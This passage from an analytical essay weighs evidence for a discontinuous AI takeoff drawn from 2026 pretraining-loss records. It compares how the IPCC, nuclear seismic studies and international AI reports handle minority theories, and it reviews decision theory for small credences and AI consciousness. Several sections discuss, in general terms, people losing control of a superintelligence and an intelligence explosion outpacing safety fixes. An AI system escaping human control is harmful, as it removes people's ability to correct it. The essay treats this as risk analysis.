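A steeper change became public in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The record covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about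 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it used to in about five years.

That is by far the largest figure in the recent evidence, but the slow earlier rate makes it look more dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If a company makes almost no progress for years, an ordinary improvement can equal many years at the old rate. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of delayed research and unused computing power took effect together. This would explain the jump without a feedback loop, but it still describes a way that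 jumps can happen, since progress can build up behind an obstacle and arrive quickly when someone removes it.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a little text.

Broader measures of ability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note in which METR researchers compare the loss data with two indexes that combine many tests, neither of which changes direction when the loss does. The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which loss does not capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127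 and 149 on one such index. OpenAI may have made progress mainly through reasoning until 2025 and mainly through pretraining in 2026, with overall ability rising steadily throughout.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with his own company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. We would expect this if part of OpenAI's sudden improvement was catching up.

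According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X on the day of Kaplan's post that better algorithms account for a large part of recent gains in ability. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that people often overestimate the figure. This makes one part of the feedback model more plausible, because automated researchers could improve algorithms much sooner than anyone could build new chip factories. But they would still need chips for their experiments, so the bottleneck remains. The charts in Kaplan's post end with three unreleased models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕見公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the newest, from November, scores well above the company's best public model. That single result could be the start of a jump or a continuation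 of an already steep trend.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports acceleration much more strongly than it supports discontinuity. Suppose an analyst thinks the year's results had an 80% chance if a large jump is coming and a 40% chance if not. The Bayes factor is then 2, which raises a credence of 5% to about 10%. The factor is modest because a continuous intelligence explosion would have produced the same results.

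### How a jump would raise the risk

People make new technologies safer largely by finding faults and fixing them. Suppose developers need six months to find and fix a serious fault in how their AI systems behave. At the present rate of progress, the systems will be half a year more advanced when the fix is ready. If ten years of progress happen in one year, the systems will be five years more advanced, and the fix may no longer work. A fault that would have caused a minor accident in one system could also go unnoticed until it appears in a far more powerful one.

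Tests on the systems before a jump would also be a poor guide to the systems after it. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A shorter explosion would give people less time to check that solution before they must rely on it.

Governments would have the same problem. Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and that American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. A slower takeoff would give more groups time to obtain powerful systems and misuse them, but it would also leave more time to write laws and improve security.

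Few published estimates of risk depend on the speed of takeoff. The closest is Christiano's 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2% and 10% also depend on the pace of progress. Both estimates suggest that speed matters a great deal, but neither distinguishes a discontinuous jump from rapid continuous progress.

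An analyst has to separate a jump from a rapid but continuous takeoff, because the baseline estimate assumes only that there will be no jump and should still include the risk from a continuous takeoff. Suppose the risk is 5% with slow progress, 30% with a rapid continuous takeoff and 50% with a jump. If the analyst is sure that progress will be slow unless there is a jump, the baseline is 5% and a jump adds 45 percentage points. If the analyst thinks that, without a jump, a rapid continuous takeoff is as likely as slow progress, the baseline is 17.5% and a jump adds 32.5 points. As evidence of acceleration accumulates, the overall estimate rises, but the part that depends on discontinuous takeoff may shrink.

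## Reporting a minority theory apart from the main estimate

In the last example, the risk was 17.5% without a discontinuous takeoff and 50% with one. An analyst who thinks such a jump is 10% likely can take the weighted average and report about 20.8%. A reader who thinks a jump is much less likely cannot correct that figure without knowing what went into it. The analyst could instead report 17.5% as the main estimate, state separately that the risk would be 50% if AI capability jumped, and explain how good the evidence for a jump is. Readers can then decide how much weight to give a jump.

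The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has reported a disputed theory about Antarctic ice separately from its main estimate.

### The ice-cliff theory

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Floating ice shelves around its edge hold back the glaciers behind them. In 2016 the climate scientists Robert DeConto and David Pollard argued that if warming destroyed these shelves, it would expose ice cliffs more than about 100 metres above the water, which would collapse under their own weight. Because the ground slopes downwards inland, each collapse would expose a taller cliff, and the retreat would sustain itself, a process called marine ice-cliff instability. DeConto and Pollard calculated that with very high emissions, Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level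 by 2100.

Nobody has seen a runaway collapse of this kind in Antarctica. DeConto and Pollard supported the theory partly by showing that it could explain high sea levels in past warm periods. In 2019 a team led by the climate scientist Tamsin Edwards found that models could reproduce those levels without cliff collapse, which removed much of that support but did not disprove the theory.

In its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, the IPCC based its main projections only on processes it could project with at least medium confidence, which excluded ice-cliff instability. It made a second set of projections that included poorly understood ice-sheet processes. For these it also used a newer version of DeConto and Pollard's model and a study that pooled ice experts' judgements by Cooke's method.

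| Sea-level rise with very high emissions | Main projection | Including poorly understood ice-sheet processes |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.77 m (0.63 to 1.01) | 0.88 m (0.63 to 1.60) |
| By 2150 | 1.32 m (0.98 to 1.88) | 1.98 m (0.98 to 4.82) |

The first figure in each cell is the median, and the range in brackets covers roughly the middle two thirds of the projections. Including the disputed processes raises the median for 2100 by only 11 centimetres, but it raises the top of the range by 59. The experts whose judgements went into the second set also considered other kinds of rapid ice loss, so the difference is not due to ice cliffs alone.

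The IPCC included the more extreme possibility in its summary for policymakers. *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a briefing by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, gives the figures as 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. The IPCC said it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching these figures, but had low confidence in the projections. In IPCC usage, confidence describes the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, while likelihood describes probability. The IPCC also called this outcome a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline, but gave no probability for it.

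Under IPCC rules, authors should represent differing scientific views where appropriate. A lone dissenter therefore influences the report mainly by publishing research that the authors have to assess. DeConto and Pollard's projections came from a single model, and the IPCC reported what would follow if the projections were right but did not change its main range to reflect them.

### What happened at Thwaites Glacier

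Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica is one of the places where scientists most feared a cliff collapse. In 2024 a team led by Mathieu Morlighem added a more physically realistic account of cliff collapse to three ice-sheet models, then removed all the floating ice in the region. This did not make Thwaites retreat any further this century in any of the models. The team then forced the simulated glacier back into deeper ground to expose a taller cliff. The ice sped up and thinned, which slowed the collapse and stabilized the cliff.

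This is substantial evidence against the theory where it mattered most. It doesn't settle whether cliffs could collapse after 2100 or elsewhere in Antarctica. Thwaites is also still losing ice because warm seawater melts it from below. Suppose a coastal planner had a 20% credence that cliff collapse would greatly raise sea level this century, and the new result had a 30% chance of appearing if that were true and an 80% chance if it were false. The planner's credence should then fall to about 9%.

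The planner can make this change without altering the main projection. In 2013 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 with very high emissions, and said that a collapse of Antarctic ice might add several tenths of a metre. By its 2021 report, opinion about the disputed processes had changed a great deal, and the possible addition had grown to more than a metre. The main range had hardly changed, at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, measured from a slightly later starting period.

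However, this stability depends on a sharp cut-off. A process that the authors rate just below medium confidence adds nothing to the main range, while one just above it counts in full. With averaging, a theory's influence grows gradually as the evidence for it improves.

### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Engineers who assess earthquake risk at American nuclear plants face similar disputes but handle them differently. In the 1980s, two large studies of plants in the central and eastern United States produced very different estimates of the hazard, partly because one of the five ground-shaking experts in one study expected much stronger shaking than the others, which greatly raised the average.

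The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance in 1997 written by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) brought the committee's procedure up to date in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. In the procedure's more elaborate forms, scientists who favour a particular model defend it at a workshop as proponents, and evaluators and rival proponents question them. The evaluators then decide which interpretations are technically defensible and how much weight to give each one. They must document their reasons, and independent reviewers check whether the evaluators have considered the full range of views.

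The evaluators enter the weights into a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever scientists disagree, for example over how large an earthquake a fault can produce. Each path through the tree gives its own estimate of the hazard. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Weight | Chance per year of shaking beyond the plant's design |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream model | 80% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Its main rival | 18% | 3 in 100,000 |
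| Minority model | 2% | 100 in 100,000 |

The weighted average, a linear pool, is about 3.3 in 100,000, and the minority model contributes 60% of it. The logic tree also keeps the separate branches, so an engineer can see that models with a combined 98% of the weight give a chance of 3 in 100,000 or less, and that only the minority model raises the average above that.

Under this procedure, evaluators hear a lone dissenter's view and decide how much weight it gets. If the 1980s study had five experts with equal votes, each expert's view got 20%, even if only one specialist in a hundred shared it. Evaluators can give such a view 1%, or zero if they find it indefensible and explain why, so a dissenter can no longer dominate the result just by being on a small panel. But evaluators who share the field's assumptions may reject a correct theory. A panel of American geologists in 1926 would probably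 have given continental drift a very small weight, and their written reasons would have looked sound at the time.

The procedure also relies on evidence that AI analysts mostly lack. Seismologists disagree about rare earthquakes, but they have records of thousands of smaller ones. Evaluators considering discontinuous takeoff could question its proponents just as hard but would have much less evidence to check the answers against.

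### Dissent in international AI reports

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of an assessment that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit. Its advisory panel included representatives of 29 countries, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report says that AI progress might level off, slow down, continue steadily or "accelerate dramatically in ways that are difficult to anticipate". It also acknowledges disagreement about how much AI will affect jobs. The 2025 edition similarly reported a range of views on whether people will lose control of AI. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

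These passages show the range of opinion but follow neither procedure. A logic tree would have put a weight on each possible course of AI progress. The IPCC's approach would have chosen one course as the main projection, then rated the evidence for a dramatic acceleration and described its consequences separately. A reader of the passage on progress learns that experts consider acceleration possible, but not whether it deserves a weight of 2% or 40%.

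The United Nations has since set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, carries a notice that it represents a broad consensus and that no member need endorse every point. *Governing AI for Humanity*, from an earlier UN advisory body, has almost the same wording. Such a notice protects members from being held to every sentence, but readers cannot tell which sentences anyone disputed.

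The panel agreed on a way to record dissent. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, explained it to the General Assembly in June, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). After drafting, each member could review the whole report and either approve it or disagree, and the report would state any disagreement at the end. No single member could block the report, and none recorded a disagreement. Ressa added that members could object to particular wording during drafting and that "dissent stays visible", but the published report does not attribute opposing positions to named members.

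The members had to work this out themselves because the resolution that created the panel set no rules of procedure, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* had suggested notes of dissenting opinions, and approval by a two-thirds majority if members of an advisory council could not agree. Shortly after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticized the report for smoothing over disagreement. They asked the panel to publish how it handles minority positions and what counts as a consensus. The sign-off procedure partly answers them, but it only helps a member who objects strongly enough to dissent in public. If every member gave a theory 5%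 credence, the report could leave it out and nobody would dissent.

Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". An analyst who treats such a report as a best estimate will therefore tend to underestimate the risk. Discontinuous takeoff is the theory most likely to be given too little weight. Bengio told the Assembly that the report deals only very briefly with AI systems that design their own successors, and that the subject deserves more. He thinks people's main blind spot is how many directions the technology might take.

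The two international assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* as well, and Ressa said the UN panel had relied on it. If both leave out a theory, the two omissions are closer to one judgement than to two separate ones.

The panel's first full report, due in 2027, could keep its consensus text and follow the IPCC's example by adding a section on outcomes that most members doubt but cannot rule out.

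### The costs of a separate report

Reporting a minority theory separately leaves readers to decide how much weight it deserves, which is the hardest judgement in the analysis and the one they are least prepared to make. Suppose two ministers read that the risk is 17.5% without a jump and 50% with one. If one gives a jump a 1% chance and the other 20%, their overall estimates are 17.8% and 24%, and neither may know enough to defend the choice. Evaluators could help by publishing both risks and the range of weights they consider defensible. Some decision rules do not need a single weight, but even these work better if someone has ruled out unreasonable weights.

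Describing a theory separately can also make it look stronger than it is. False balance means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles on climate change in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained it. Most climate scientists had accepted a human contribution well before the end of that period.

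Stating the numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2016 experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler, people saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Those who also read a comment from an economist on each side were worse at distinguishing claims that nearly all the economists accepted from claims that divided them. So if an AI risk report gave Orch OR a full page, with quotations from Hameroff and a critic, readers might think that neuroscientists are evenly split, even if the page included the survey in which quantum theories came last. A sentence or two would be more proportionate.

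The opposite danger is that readers will ignore anything outside the main estimate. Kopp and colleagues examined how regional bodies interpret the IPCC's sea-level projections and simplify them for practical use in *Communicating uncertainty and ambiguity*. Each simplification could drop the low-confidence outcome. A city engineer may see only a table that stops at 1.01 metres and take that as the worst case, although even the main projection leaves about a one in six chance of a larger rise. Putting the low-confidence outcome in the same table as the main one, as the IPCC did in its summary chart, makes it harder to drop.

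A minority theory can also gain enough evidence to belong in the main estimate. The evidence for rapid AI progress changed so much during 2026 that a footnote on the subject from January would have been badly out of date by December. A report that separates a theory from the main estimate should therefore say what evidence would move it there, so that no one leaves it in a footnote out of habit.

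Finally, several minority theories may matter together even if each one seems negligible. Suppose the main estimate is 1%, and there are ten rival theories, at most one of which can be true. Each has a credence of 0.5% and would put the risk at 50%. There is then a 5% chance that one of them is true, which raises the overall risk to about 3.5%, more than three times the main estimate. A reader who considers the theories one at a time may reasonably dismiss each as unlikely and miss their combined effect, so a report needs to calculate it even if it otherwise keeps the theories apart.

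## Deciding what to do when the credence is small

A minister who reads about a minority theory apart from the main estimate still has to decide whether to act on it. The usual method is to compare expected losses, which are possible losses multiplied by their probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 that will happen only if the theory is true. Someone with a credence of w in the theory expects to lose 100w by doing nothing, so the precaution is worth its cost if w is above 10%. In general:

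break-even credence = cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

If the loss is a billion instead of 100, the break-even credence is one in 100 million. If losses can be arbitrarily large, a theory that almost nobody believes can outweigh everything else a government cares about.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with many times that amount. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would bring 100 livres at one in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 20,000 livres, but Pascal answers that he is much less likely to deliver that much.

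The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is:

1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

He hands over the wallet.

Pascal could refuse the mugger as long as his credence fell faster than the promised reward grew. He lost when he gave a single probability that the mugger could keep any promise, however large, because the mugger then only had to name a large enough reward. But it is hard to justify a credence that always falls fast enough, because someone who could grant a quadrillion days of life might find it no harder to grant ten quadrillion.

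The problem arises even without claims of magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it. An AI analyst could face a similar demand from anyone whose theory implies that a certain kind of chip will lead to the loss of 10³⁰ future lives.

### Why every rule has a cost

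*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

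Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three defects:

- It is timid, meaning that it sometimes rejects any increase in a reward, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- It is reckless, meaning that it gives up any guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough reward.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

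The proof follows the devil's trades. Anyone who isn't timid will accept some trade at every step, and so ranks each ticket above the one before. If their ranking is transitive, they must also rank the last ticket above the first, which is recklessness.

Timidity usually comes from a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the ceiling, and a fair coin gives someone either those years or an hour of misery. The person would refuse to swap this for a coin that gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery, because the extra second matters more than all the extra years. A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes the importance of helping people here depend on how well life has gone in distant galaxies, because good lives there bring the total closer to the ceiling.

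Recklessness leads to different problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. A reckless person would prefer the gamble to any prize it could produce, and so would always want to trade the winnings for another try. Reckless people would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that devotes nearly all its resources to a search for infinite value, even as it grows more and more certain that the search will fail.

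Beckstead and Thomas say less about non-transitivity, which already has a large literature. Its best-known danger is that someone with circular preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up with the ticket they started with.

Uncertainty about values can also produce recklessness. Suppose a person averages several moral theories by expected utility, and one of them sets no upper limit on value. The average then has no upper limit either, however small that theory's weight. A tiny credence in a moral theory can therefore settle a decision, just as a tiny credence in a scientific theory can.

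### Accept, ignore or shrink

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however small the chance. This is counterintuitive, but people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

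Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept the stranger conclusion that which of two options is better could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither option changes the past. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind such arguments conflict with fanaticism itself, so they can support it only in a restricted form. The practical objection to fanaticism is that there will always be another story with higher stakes, so a fanatic has no stopping point. Ord and colleagues' reply about the dropped pencil, that baseless possibilities cancel out, works only when the stories on both sides are equally baseless.

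Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that maximizing expected value can make people almost certain to end up poor and near death for no good reason. A person lives only once and can't repeat a long-shot gamble often enough to make a win likely. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for one person's own life than for morality, because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices.

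Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities is somewhat arbitrary. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because men of that age ignore this risk. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and could happen in 100 equally likely ways. Each way has a one in 100,000 chance, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each of them would ignore the catastrophe.

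Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, a method they call tail discounting. But a chance of saving one life would still count for more than a chance of saving a billion lives if the first chance were slightly above the threshold and the second slightly below it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a third approach in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant averaging five stars from three reviews with one averaging 4.75 from 200. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled a similar problem by treating every beer as if it had ten additional reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

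Karnofsky applies the same idea to claims about how much good an action will do. Suppose experience suggests that the values of actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action has a value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The best overall estimate is:

X / (X² + 1)

A claimed payoff of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so Pascal has less reason to pay the mugger as the promised payoff grows.

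The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Under a bell curve, an action 1,000 times better than a typical one is practically impossible, yet a few actions, such as the campaign to eradicate smallpox, have done far more good than most. A starting distribution that left more room for such successes would shrink large claims less. The strength of the adjustment is also a matter of judgement. When BeerAdvocate changed the number of additional reviews, its rankings changed dramatically. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, which protects him from some muggings but not all.

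Analysts also risk discounting a minority theory twice. If an analyst chose a credence of 2% partly because most fringe theories fail, shrinking the expected loss for the same reason would count those failures again. Karnofsky's adjustment is more useful for the conditional risk, which is often a rough guess that nobody has checked against a record of similar guesses.

### Whether 1% is a tiny probability

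Credences of 1% to 10% are far larger than the ones that cause these paradoxes. They are at least 100 times Buffon's threshold and trillions of times Monton's. Insuring a home against fire isn't fanatical, even though the chance of a fire in any year is below 1%. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people regarded an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Those people mishandled ordinary risks, and ignoring a 1% chance that a theory is true would be a similar mistake.

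Whether a tiny credence dominates a decision also depends on the size of the stakes. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a one in a quadrillion chance of it represents 0.000008 expected deaths, too few to dominate any serious decision. Tiny credences dominate only when the analyst counts enormous numbers of future lives. A government concerned mainly with people now alive can therefore use expected value for discontinuous takeoff without worrying about Pascal's mugging.

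The credence in a theory is not the probability that a particular action will help. Suppose an analyst gives discontinuous takeoff a 5% credence and thinks that, if it is coming, a small research grant would have a one in a million chance of preventing the resulting disaster. The grant then has a one in 20 million chance of preventing the disaster. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work with such low odds of success to voting, where one ballot is also very unlikely to change the result. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a comparison with wearing a seat belt. It accepts that wearing one is reasonable, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice at all for one in a million odds of a very large reward. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, and a driver benefits from the habit over thousands of trips.

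The credence may also be inflated, since people tend to give higher figures when asked for a percentage than when asked for odds. An analyst who relies on a 1% figure should check that it isn't just the smallest number the respondents thought of.

### Decisions with a range of credences

Sometimes the evidence does not justify any single credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Suppose the defensible credences in a theory run from 1% to 20%, and the loss if the theory is true is again 100. A precaution would prevent that loss but itself cause a loss of 10. The expected loss from doing nothing is between 1 and 20.

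| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the better worst case | Highest expected loss is 20 for doing nothing and 10 for the precaution | Precaution |
| Choose the option with the smaller possible regret | Doing nothing could be worse by 10, the precaution by 9 | Precaution |
| Give the worst case 30% weight and the best case 70% | Doing nothing scores 6.7 and the precaution 10 | Do nothing |
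| Allow any option that is best for some credence in the range | Doing nothing is best below 10%, the precaution above it | Either |

These rules disagree only because the range includes the break-even credence of 10%. They would all favour doing nothing if the range were 1% to 8%, and the precaution if it were 12% to 20%. Analysts therefore often need to know only whether the whole range lies above or below the break-even point.

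Judging by the worst case gives a lot of power to whoever sets the top of the range. One alarmed expert who persuades the analyst to raise the top from 8% to 11% can reverse the decision, even if everyone else considers 1% more reasonable. Someone who considers every credence from 0% to 100% defensible would buy any precaution that costs less than the loss.

The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out a weakness in the permissive rule. Suppose a person's credence in a claim ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and another pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The rule allows the person to refuse each bet when it is offered, although taking both would guarantee a profit of $5. Supporters of imprecise probabilities reply that people should plan for both bets together, but an analyst often doesn't know which decisions will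 come next.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends supplementing a single probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", with two other measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The difference between them is ignorance. In Lohn's example of the half-hidden die, the Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6.

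An expert can express these with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The probability depends only on the first two:

p = C / (C + N)

This distinguishes two kinds of 2% credence in a theory. An expert who has studied the theory thoroughly and found it weak might report 0.02, 0.98 and 0. Another who has barely heard of it might report 0.001, 0.049 and 0.95. Both reports imply a probability of 2%, but the theory's Plausibility is 2% for the first expert and about 95% for the second.

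The same method might clarify the 250-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned groups. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and still reach probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. They would then agree about the evidence for danger but disagree about how much evidence there is for safety. Nobody asked the two groups about this, so it is only a possibility. Lohn thinks policymakers should also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

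Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, Dempster's rule, which sets aside the conflict between them, gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats that conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be less practised at judging Belief than probability.

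A high Plausibility can also mislead. A theory that nobody has examined has a Plausibility near 100%, which sounds alarming but reflects only the lack of research. Lohn suggests that high figures might motivate stronger policy, but they are a better argument for research, because precautions against every unexamined theory would take more resources than anyone has.

### AI systems that might be conscious

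In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. For the sake of argument, they count a chance of one in 1,000 as non-negligible. They also argue that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030, so people should begin preparing now.

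To estimate the chance, Sebo and Long consider conditions that various theories propose for consciousness, such as living tissue, a body or a global workspace. For each condition, they ask how likely it is to be both necessary for consciousness and missing from AI systems in 2030. Multiplying the chances of clearing each obstacle gives an overall chance. With invented figures, suppose there is an 80% chance that living tissue is necessary, and a 40% chance that each of nine other conditions is both necessary and missing:

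0.2 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.002

The result is one in 500, twice the threshold, although the assumptions are quite sceptical.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs, since raising the 80% to 91% lowers the result to about 0.09%, just under the threshold. Multiplication also treats the obstacles as independent, but many of them come from rival theories. If global workspace theory is right, for example, living tissue is probably unnecessary. Shiller and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over the theories, and arrived at 8% for the language models of 2024. That figure depends on their choice of starting probability, but it is 80 times the threshold. Theories that rule out conscious chips would need almost 99% of the weight to bring it below 0.1%.

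Critics can more easily attack the threshold. If a one in 1,000 chance is enough, insects qualify easily, and thermostats might qualify for anyone who gives a little credence to the view that simple information processing produces experience. The usual reply is that people can weigh a being's interests in proportion to the chance that it has any, so a doubtful case counts for much less than a human. But software is easy to copy. A million copies of a program with a 0.1% chance of consciousness would count as 1,000 expected subjects, although the copies are probably either all conscious or all not. If so, someone who made large sacrifices for them would have a 99.9% chance of helping nobody, which is a mild version of Pascal's problem.

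A conscious AI system might be unable to feel pleasure or suffering. An analyst who thinks that only these matter morally should multiply the credence that a system is conscious by the chance that it can feel them if it is conscious.

Even so, the argument supports measures that have few drawbacks. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, in case such models have welfare. This measure is easy to justify even if the credence that they do is only 1%. A ban on shutting down AI systems would need far stronger evidence, because it could leave a dangerous system running.

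### When a test is worth more than a better guess

Suppose the credence in a theory is 5%. If the theory is true and people ignore it, they lose 100. A precaution would prevent all of that loss, but people lose 10 by taking it. Without further evidence, the best choice is to do nothing, with an expected loss of 5. A perfect test would let people take the precaution only if the theory is true. The expected loss would then be 5% of 10, or 0.5, so the test is worth up to 4.5.

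Refining the credence may be worth nothing. With a break-even point of 10%, doing nothing would still be the best choice if a careful survey of experts raised the credence from 5% to 8%. The survey would help only if it had some chance of raising the credence above 10%.

| What the analyst can do first | Expected loss | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | – |
| A survey that can't move the credence above 8% | 5 | 0 |
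| A test that is right 90% of the time, whether the theory is true or false | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| A perfect test | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A weak test has the same problem as the survey. A positive result with a Bayes factor of 2 would raise the credence from 5% to about 9.5%, which is still too low to justify the precaution. Delay also reduces a test's value. If there is a 20% chance that the loss would occur before a perfect test's result arrived, the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 1.4.

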